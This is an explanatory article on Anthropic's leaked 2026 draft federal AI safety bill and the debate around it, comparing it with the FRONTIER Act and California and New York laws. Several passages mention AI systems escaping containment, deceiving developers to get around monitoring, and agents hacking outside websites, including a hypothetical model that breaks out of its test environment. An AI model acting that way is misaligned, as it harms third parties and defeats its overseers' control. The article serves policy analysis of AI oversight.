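# Dario Amodei's admission of mistakes at Anthropic and the leaked federal AI safety bill of October 2026

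## What happened in October 2026?

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had been privately showing congressional offices a draft of a federal AI safety bill. Anthropic presents itself as the AI developer most concerned with safety, and it had spent months calling for stricter rules on its own industry. Several prominent safety advocates judged the draft weaker than a bill already before Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded to them that Sunday. On 21 October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied directly to one of the critics, conceding some mistakes and defending the company's record. In early December he was more specific about what had gone wrong.

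Under the draft, a court could block an AI model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Two misreadings of these terms took hold early. A model that threatened to seriously injure 51 people and kill none could qualify, but some headlines mentioned only deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* put the figure at "50 deaths", and KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026) also omits injuries from its title. The test also covers harm that a model threatens to cause, so the government could act before anyone died, although the phrase "death threshold" suggests otherwise. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to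 Lawmakers* (2026) correctly uses the words "imminently risk", and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) includes both the injuries and the threat in its headline.

### The people and the vocabulary

Amodei and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. By June 2026 it was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Amodei calls its strategy a "race to the top". By building some of the most capable models responsibly, the company aims to press its competitors to raise their own standards. He has also become one of the industry's more outspoken advocates of restraint. In CBS News' September interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said, "We need to slow down."

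The critic Amodei answered in October was Nathan Calvin of Encode (also known as Encode AI), an American advocacy group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Reports differ on Calvin's job title. The technology site The Next Web called him general counsel on 20 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) and chief strategy officer a day later (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Press accounts from 2025 also call him general counsel, so chief strategy officer may be a newer job or an error.

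A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. The leaked draft sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, the California AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

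An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models and examines its safety practices, roughly as an auditor examines a company's accounts. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developer cannot direct or stop. It is one of three dangers identified in the draft, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which forbids them to. Almost all binding American AI safety rules so far have come from the states, so a weak federal ceiling could leave the country with less regulation than it had before.

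### From the June proposals to the September draft

Anthropic had already made its proposals public in June. On 10 June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state AI regulation unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic AI risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Around the same time it published a set of policy proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, and Amodei argued for them in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then the company had mainly backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety practices. The framework went further and called for testing, audits and a power to stop a release.

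In July two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan safety bill against which critics later judged Anthropic's text. Opposition to regulation of any kind remained strong. In August David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

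According to Anthropic, the draft began when policymakers in Congress who had heard the company argue for its framework asked to see it as a bill. Amodei later wrote that he had told his team to go ahead. The last edit is dated 29 September.

Washington had by then spent six months rethinking its attitude to AI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Before that, Bullock writes, Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months and had concentrated on overriding state laws. In June the administration took another Anthropic model, Fable, offline and told the company to fix a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought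 the demand was impossible to meet (*AI #173*). Anthropic also had to explain to Congress why Claude had hacked outsiders, and sent a letter, which it later walked back, blaming a misconfiguration. Meanwhile the states kept legislating. Illinois passed a bill, SB 315, in the spring (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*), and California's governor had set a November deadline for a study of a "kill switch" for frontier AI. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and filed its public prospectus on 26 October, five days after Amodei's reply to Calvin. The timing gave critics a reason to suspect commercial motives, but it isn't evidence of why any particular clause of the draft was written as it was.

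### What kind of document it was

Politico based its report on three anonymous people with knowledge of the effort and a copy of the confidential draft. By 19 October a 37-page text was also circulating on LinkedIn, where Luis Alberto Montezuma, who posts about data and privacy policy, had attached it in full. Rijo reviewed that copy for the trade site PPC Land. Every page carries the header "Discussion Draft / Privileged & Confidential / Attorney Work Product". The text lists no sponsor, bill number or committee, and the word "Anthropic" does not appear in it. Rijo therefore treated it as unverified.

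That caution was reasonable for someone who had only the document, but Anthropic had already confirmed where the draft came from. A spokesperson told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson called these "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company's head of federal affairs then discussed the text in public under his own name.

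The draft was authentic, but no member of Congress had introduced or publicly adopted it, and it was visibly unfinished. The findings section, where a bill normally sets out the facts that justify it, is empty. The short title appears in brackets with three options, including the "Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act". Penalty amounts and time limits are bracketed or blank, and the text repeatedly refers to an "[Enforcement Authority]" even though its definitions assign that role to the Department of Commerce.

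These gaps fit Anthropic's description of the draft as material for discussion, but the draft is more than a loose list of ideas. Its 37 pages contain definitions, a schedule of evaluations, a court procedure and a clause overriding state law, all in statutory language that a congressional office could have copied into a bill. Critics had good reason to take the wording seriously, since such wording can end up in law when nobody objects to it early.

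### From the leak to Amodei's reply

Politico's story appeared on Friday 16 October and drew criticism almost at once. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, was among the first to object, and Mowshowitz published a long analysis the next day. Calvin said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". Critics objected to the level of harm needed to block a model, the burden on the government in court, the lack of licensing for evaluators, and the override of state law.

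Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X on Sunday 18 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length. Cimino wrote that the draft translated the framework into legislative language and that Anthropic had shared it with "a small number of congressional offices" already working on the subject. He said it left out some things that Anthropic would eventually like to see in law, partly because Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI development were not yet ready to become policy. He promised to revise the section on preemption and said that Anthropic was open to discussing the harm threshold and the court procedure.

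Mowshowitz objected that Cimino's reply dealt with details and missed the central problem, which was that Anthropic had chosen to offer Congress such a text at all, and as late as September. Bills change during negotiation, and an opening offer from the company with the strongest reputation for safety can become the most that anyone else asks for.

Two further criticisms appeared on Monday 19 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Shakeel Hashim, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and read like a victory for the company's business interests. Calvin wrote on X that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. He also listed nine things Anthropic had done over the previous year, including enormous purchases of computing power and a loosening of its own safety policy,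 and asked in effect what sort of company it now was. By Tuesday the row had reached the wider political press. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026), in Semafor, reported that the company had "found itself on the defensive". Stanciuc reported that Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption wording, which it now called "not precise enough".

Amodei answered Calvin on X early on Wednesday 21 October. He thanked Calvin for his work and agreed that some of the examples on his list "were mistakes by Anthropic", but rejected the overall charge. He countered Calvin's nine items with nine Anthropic decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. The post had more than 800,000 views by the time Constantin wrote about it that day. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted it in full the following week in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He praised Amodei for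 replying at length and with substance, but disagreed with parts of the reply.

The exchange therefore had two subjects from the start, though later accounts often treat them as one. Cimino was defending the draft bill, while Amodei was mostly defending Anthropic. The bill was only the last of the nine items in front of him, and he said rather little about it in October.

### The December statement

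Amodei gave a fuller account of the draft about seven weeks after the leak, in another long post on X. He published it at 05:42 universal time on 7 December (the evening of 6 December in California). The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, known in English as Phoenix) printed the complete text in translation on the afternoon of 7 December, in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026).

This post was also a reply, but there is no proof that it was to Calvin. Amodei thanks someone and that person's colleagues for their work on strong guardrails for AI, then disputes the person's article, which argued that Anthropic's conduct did not match its public positions. Calvin and Encode would fit that description, but so would several other advocates. 凤凰网 reported only that Amodei was responding to doubts about Anthropic's stance on regulation.

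In his December post, Amodei made his first detailed admission about the bill. He took responsibility for how Anthropic had packaged the text and for the breadth of its preemption clause, and he disclosed that he had never read the draft. He also described it as less than a first draft of a full legislative package. That description fits poorly with the October statement, in which the spokesperson called it "this bill" and urged Congress to act on its policies, although the blanks and brackets in the document partly support his description.

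Most of the post was about the future. Amodei expected the next few months to be intense for AI legislation and said he would take part personally, in the states as well as in Washington. He committed Anthropic to supporting mandatory testing and audits, access for evaluators similar to that of employees, and federal rules that would mainly set minimum standards.

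## How would Anthropic's draft bill have regulated AI companies?

The September draft centred on mandatory testing and outside audits. It would have affected companies mostly through the plans, reports and inspections it required whether or not a model posed a threat. A government would seldom have used the power to block a model, though the October debate focused on it. Some of the routine requirements went further than those in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that critics preferred. The inspections were the weak point, because evaluators needed no licence and no federal regulator could set a standard for their work.

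### Which companies the draft would have covered

The draft sorted companies by their revenue and the computation they used to train a model. It defined a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data, like those behind Claude and ChatGPT) that took more than 10^25 operations to train. According to Rijo, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or "other material modification". If the draft had counted only the original run, a company could have stayed under the threshold by moving more of the training into later stages.

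The draft bill would have classed any company that had trained such a model, or had started to, as a frontier developer. Developers with at least $500 million in revenue would have fallen into a higher tier. California's SB 53 uses the same revenue figure, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, but its computing threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the draft bill's.

The lower threshold makes the draft broader and would probably keep it effective for longer. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so each year more capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts at 10^26 and allows the Commerce Department to raise that number but never to lower it.

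Revenue is a poorer guide to danger than computation, because a company can spend billions on training before it sells anything. Under Anthropic's draft, such a company would have stayed out of the upper tier as long as its sales were small. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. This only partly solves the problem, because a company with no sales would still fall below both tiers.

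The heaviest duties apply only to the bigger companies. According to Rijo's summary, "the biggest AI labs" would have had to pay for outside evaluation, which suggests the $500 million tier. If so, Anthropic's draft would have required outside evaluators at companies well below the size at which the FRONTIER Act requires licensed ones.

### What covered companies would have had to do

A covered company would have had to write a safety framework, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's story. A safety framework is a company's plan for checking whether its models have dangerous abilities and deciding what to do if they do. A transparency report describes, among other things, how the company assessed the model's risks.

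Anthropic could easily have met these duties. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. A duty to publish a plan also does little to ensure that the plan is good. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

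Rijo writes that the draft would make companies report dangerous incidents "within days", but the time limits were not settled. By comparison, SB 53 gives companies 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. The FRONTIER Act gives a company 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Critical incidents under that bill include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

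The draft did better on dangers that arise inside a company. Hashim, otherwise one of its harshest critics, praises its provisions on security protocols and says it had ways of handling containment failure and automated AI research. He considers all of these meaningful improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

Security protocols are measures to stop outsiders or disloyal employees from stealing or tampering with a model. A containment failure occurs when a model gets out of the computing environment its developer meant to keep it in. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design and train their successors, and the fear is that development could then outpace human supervision. Any of these problems can arise with a model that a company has never released, so a law that dealt only with public releases would not cover them.

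Containment became a practical concern in the summer of 2026, when leading companies disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked or probed outside websites and platforms. Bot Mutiny quotes the news site TechCrunch's complaint that the risks in the draft were "a little bit far afield" from such incidents. The complaint is fair about blocking orders, since none of the reported incidents appears to have reached the level of harm required for one, but it is less fair about the draft as a whole, which also had provisions on containment.

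The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but in a different way. Every three months, large developers under the act would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models.

The drafters had not settled the fines, so nobody can say how much force any of Anthropic's proposed duties would have had. They also left open the appropriation, the sum Congress would set aside. In June, Anthropic had argued for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). A duty binds a company with billions in revenue only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, specifies a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

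### The independent evaluators

The draft relied on outside evaluators to check whether companies were meeting these duties. An evaluator would register with the Commerce Department and then assess a company and its frontier models every 180 days. The company would choose the evaluator and could pay it, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning an imminent danger from one of the three sources named in the draft, would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

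Twice a year is close to the interval in the FRONTIER Act, which requires a report at least every six months. A Massachusetts bill on which Anthropic disagreed with other technology companies would require evaluations more often, every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

The FRONTIER Act has two ways to deal with models changing between assessments held at fixed intervals. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. Evaluators must also send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new information overturns an earlier favourable finding.

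Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so the Commerce Department wouldn't learn anything the company hid from the evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers must give evaluators timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Developers may impose confidentiality rules, but the evaluator's report must describe any material limit on what it could examine. Bullock considered Anthropic's draft reasonable in general and thought auditor access was one of its better features.

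### A company's first year under the draft

An invented company shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that Congress had passed the draft as written, and that Harrow AI has revenue of $800 million a year. In January Harrow finishes the first training run of a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

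6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is just under the draft's threshold. In February Harrow adds a round of reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^24 operations. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which makes Harrow a frontier developer, and its revenue puts it in the upper tier. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act the model would not count as a frontier model, because it used only about a ninth of the computation they require.

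Harrow writes and publishes a safety framework and sets up its security measures. It chooses an evaluator from the Commerce Department's register and agrees a fixed fee. In April it releases the model with a transparency report. If the 180 days run from February, the first assessment is due in August and the next the following February.

In June, during an internal test, the model gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company's website. Harrow would presumably have to report this to the Commerce Department as a critical safety incident. The reporting deadline and the penalty for failing to report would depend on the numbers Congress had filled in where the draft left blanks.

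The evaluator begins its next assessment in December. In the third week its staff discover that the model can plan and carry out an attack on a regional power grid, and that Harrow's safeguards don't stop it. They finish the assessment at the end of January. In Politico's account of the draft, the 72 hours start then, so this rule would not oblige them to warn anyone in December. The FRONTIER Act starts the clock when the evaluator determines that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, which in this example is more than a month earlier, and requires the referral "as soon as practicable" within that limit.

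Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court for a blocking order once the warning arrived, but it could not suspend the model itself.

### Licensing the evaluators

Harrow chose and paid its evaluator. The draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would therefore compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

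His argument holds even if nobody takes a bribe. An evaluator that looks hard for faults takes up its client's time and may delay a profitable release. Evaluators know that the client can hire a more lenient one next time. Anthropic's payment rule would stop a company from paying only if the report is favourable, but the company could still switch evaluators. TechCrunch similarly wrote that it was "not clear" how the system would keep payments from influencing the evaluation.

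Bullock had made this argument in July about the auditing rules in Illinois's new AI safety law. The law requires auditors to show "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but gives no agency explicit power to define those terms. He expected auditing in Illinois to weaken until only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit discouraged companies from hiring auditors who approve everything.

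This is a prediction about a market that barely exists, but there is a precedent in finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

Companies hire and pay their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act too, but an evaluator of a very large developer needs a licence. To get one, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Commerce Department must find every element of the plan adequate. The department must revoke the licence if the evaluator stops being independent, departs significantly from its plan, or relies on methods that new technology has made obsolete.

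The department must also revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The evaluator can keep its licence by showing that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This works against the incentive Bullock describes, because an evaluator that overlooks a problem to please one client risks losing all its clients.

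The House bill also has weaknesses. Licensed evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The threat of losing their licence would therefore be nearly all that deters careless evaluations, and its strength would depend on the department's willingness to revoke licences. A developer must state in writing how it will respond to an evaluator's recommendations, but the bill leaves the question of when it must take corrective action to later regulations.

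Licensing would also apply only to the very largest companies. A developer that is merely "large" must hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. That auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. The developer may pay the auditor, again on condition that the payment doesn't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Harrow would count as "large" if it trained a model above 10^26 operations and spent $1 billion on development. The FRONTIER Act would then require one annual check by an unlicensed auditor, while Anthropic's draft would require two. The critics' comparison is right about the largest companies, including Anthropic, but much less clear for companies of Harrow's size.

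| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Incident reports | Within days, with time limits still unsettled | Within 72 hours |
| Regular evaluation | Every 180 days | At least every six months for very large developers; a yearly compliance audit for large ones |
| Evaluator's status | Registered, able to self-certify | Licensed for very large developers |
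| Evaluator's warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment | Within 72 hours of determining that the danger exists |
| Standards for evaluators | No power for the Commerce Department to set them | The Commerce Department must set them and can revise them |
| Fines | Amounts in brackets or blank | Up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches |

### Rules that only Congress could change

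Evaluator standards are one part of a larger difference over rulemaking, a government agency's power to write detailed, binding regulations under a law. Congress grants this power when it can't foresee every technical question or when the answers are likely to change. Bullock's main reservation about Anthropic's draft was its weaker rulemaking power.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and orders it to review them at least once a year. The department must also write the rules for licensing evaluators and set minimum requirements for their assessments. A regulator with such powers could reject a framework as thin as the one Bullock attributes to xAI.

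According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never have allowed the department to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. He called it "remarkably rigid". The draft would also have overridden state laws on the same subjects, so anyone who wanted stricter rules would have needed Congress to pass another law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, told Hashim that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

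Purser's objection is hard to answer, especially for Anthropic. Hashim notes that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as early as 2027. If Clark is roughly right, tests that Congress approved in 2026 could be out of date before the second round of evaluations. Anthropic had also taken the opposite position a year earlier, when it endorsed SB 53 and argued that regulation has to evolve with the technology and that regulators should be able to update the rules as needed.

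Bullock suggested that the change might come from distrust of the executive branch. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, because in June the Trump administration used export controls to shut down two of the company's most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. A company with that experience might well prefer a law that leaves officials little discretion. Hashim and Mowshowitz offer a similar but less sympathetic explanation, that Anthropic had come to worry more about what the government might do to it than about whether the government could restrain the industry.

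Distrust of officials is a reasonable ground for limiting their discretion, whether or not they are hostile to Anthropic. Bullock himself warned in July that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. A department led by a sceptic might write weak standards or license weak evaluators.

But fixed rules block good regulations along with bad ones. American law already has a milder safeguard. The FRONTIER Act requires the department to follow the ordinary procedure for federal regulations, which means publishing a proposal and taking public comments before adopting a rule. Congress could also let an agency move a standard in one direction only. The FRONTIER Act does this with its computing threshold, which can be changed only to cover fewer models. Anthropic could have proposed a similar power to make evaluator standards stricter, with little risk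 that officials would use it to weaken them.

Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, listed how rules would be updated among four main criticisms of the draft. Hashim reports that Cimino suggested later policy proposals would address some of the issues other than preemption. His most specific remark on evaluators, made while discussing state law, was that Anthropic wanted to make it clearer that states would keep "an important role" in setting standards for them.

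That would make the system less rigid, since a state legislature could act when Congress didn't. But Bullock argued in July that a state such as Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to run a complicated auditing programme for companies in other states. State standards would be better than none, but they would not replace a federal agency with the staff to inspect evaluators and the authority to remove the bad ones.

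### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as one part of a much larger proposal. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call (2026). Bullock writes that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan said Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks had motivated her to support such a bill.

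Bullock called the proposal the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it without changes. He objected, among other things, that a company might not have to do anything meaningful if an evaluator found its safeguards inadequate. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, was blunter, calling it a "visibility" bill that gave the government information but no control.

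Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety portion as a separate bill on 23 July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the earlier draft as the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation. The new text was stricter than that draft in several places. It cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and created a public register of large frontier developers, as another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out. It also required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether evaluators were still independent of the AI industry, and gave the Commerce Department emergency powers over dangerous models.

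The bill appears to have got no further than introduction. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers already doubted in June that the parent proposal could pass a committee or the full House, because parts of the industry and various members of Congress opposed it. Bullock noted that neither sponsor seemed to have the support of their party's leaders.

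The Senate has been working on its own bill. In October Politico reported that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Some safety groups and another Democrat, Maria Cantwell, were resisting it because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

Congress also has little time to act, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill not passed by then lapses. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, where members could borrow from the FRONTIER Act, the Senate talks or any later text from Anthropic.

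## What is the 50-casualty or $1 billion trigger, and is it too high?

Under Anthropic's draft, a court could block a model only if it threatened harm above a fixed size. The 50-casualty and $1 billion figures come almost word for word from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses them too, though critics often treated them as Anthropic's invention. The stronger complaint is that California uses the figures to decide which risks a company must assess and disclose, while the draft would have used them to decide when the government may step in. They are poorly suited to that second use, and lowering them would fix only part of the problem.

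### The wording

Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that more than 50 people will die or be seriously hurt, or that property damage will exceed $1 billion. The way a company builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model must also "materially contribute" to that harm. The harm must arise "from a single incident".

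A blocking order would also require the risk to be imminent and to have one of three causes. TechSpot, citing Politico, lists these as the creation or release of a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, and a cyberattack.

Some of this wording is broad. A model need only contribute materially to the harm, so it would count even if a terrorist did most of the work and the model supplied a crucial step. Because the wording includes "storage", it also covers a model that a company has never released but that someone could steal.

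"Imminent" is the hardest word to pin down. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) lists it among the details that will decide whether such a bill works. The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which clarifies the term only a little. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone trying. An attack might come next week, in three years or never. The government can act at once if "imminent" describes the model's ability, but it may have to wait for evidence of a plot if the word describes the attack. For biological weapons, that choice probably matters more than whether the casualty figure is 50 or 20.

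The two figures are alternative triggers and can't be combined. TechSpot joked that under the draft, $999 million of damage and 49 deaths "isn't really a problem". A risk of exactly that size would fall short, but two serious injuries in addition to the 49 deaths would be enough.

### What falls outside it

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that is large in total but spread over many events. If a model gave bad medical advice that killed 200 people in 200 towns over a year, no single incident would come near 50 casualties. The case also wouldn't qualify because bad advice isn't one of the three causes.

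Fraud is less clearly covered. A model that cheated two million people out of $1,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but officials would still have to show that the whole campaign was one incident and that it counted as a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. California's law is broader on the second point because its list of causes includes crimes such as theft when a model commits them without meaningful human oversight.

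The draft, as Politico summarised it, also lists fewer kinds of weapons than SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the draft's trigger covers only biological weapons, it would not cover a model that helped a group make nerve gas, however many people were in danger, unless one of the other two causes also applied.

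The draft also did not make AI that speeds up AI development a ground for blocking a model, though it dealt with automated research elsewhere. This omission is odd for Anthropic in particular, because the framework it published in June named that danger as one of four catastrophic risks, according to Quartz. The danger would also be hard to fit into the trigger, since a company that lost control of a fast-improving system might have no specific incident or casualty count to point to until very late.

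### Where the numbers came from

The idea of a numerical threshold goes back to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered "critical harm", which included "mass casualties" from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and certain crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill gave no number for mass casualties. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, a category the later texts dropped.

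SB 53 followed in 2025. An early version set the threshold at "more than 100 people" or more than $1 billion, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final text lowered the first figure to 50, which broadened the bill's reach, but another change narrowed it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the early version as covering harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law kept only the single incident, so the early version would have been much more likely to cover the fraud campaign described above.

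Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, was right that the company had taken the threshold from California. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) opens its definition with the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which also appears in Anthropic's draft.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher casualty threshold. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion of damage. It was also narrower because, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, so the figure of 100 describes the bill as first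 passed.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the figures decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Which models a company may not release |
| SB 53, early version (2025) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Which risks a company must plan for and disclose |
| SB 53, as signed (2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Which risks a company must plan for and disclose |
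| RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Which models a company may not release |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A company's duties, and when the Commerce Department may suspend a model |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | When a court may block a model |

### Why the same number does different work

Under SB 53, the figures determine which risks a company must write about. Each large developer must cover catastrophic risks in its published safety framework, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. It must also send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters. A high threshold in such a law spares companies from reporting on small dangers. If legislators set it too high, the public learns less than it should, but the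 threshold doesn't stop anyone from acting on a danger they know about.

A threshold for government action has a different drawback from a threshold for disclosure. Suppose the Commerce Department has good evidence that a model will probably help someone kill 30 people next month. With a 50-person threshold in a disclosure law, the company may not have had to discuss that danger in its published plan, but with the same threshold in the draft, the department can't get a blocking order.

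SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both prohibited a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This made the company responsible before release, without the government first having to find an emergency. A high casualty or dollar threshold weakened the prohibition, but other wording in each bill, such as "unreasonable", let a court consider how likely the harm was and how much the company had done to prevent it.

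Cimino is therefore right that the number came from "existing standards in California law", but that defence doesn't fully describe the threshold's effect, because California legislators had chosen 50 people for a law about plans and reports.

The critics' preferred bill has the same weakness, though they mentioned it less often. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill also defines using 50 people and $1 billion. The summary describes this as the only way any federal body may restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The House bill accepts a longer list of causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons and several violent crimes, and its procedure places fewer demands on the government. But the objection that 50 casualties is too many to wait for applies to both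 texts.

### What the numbers mean in practice

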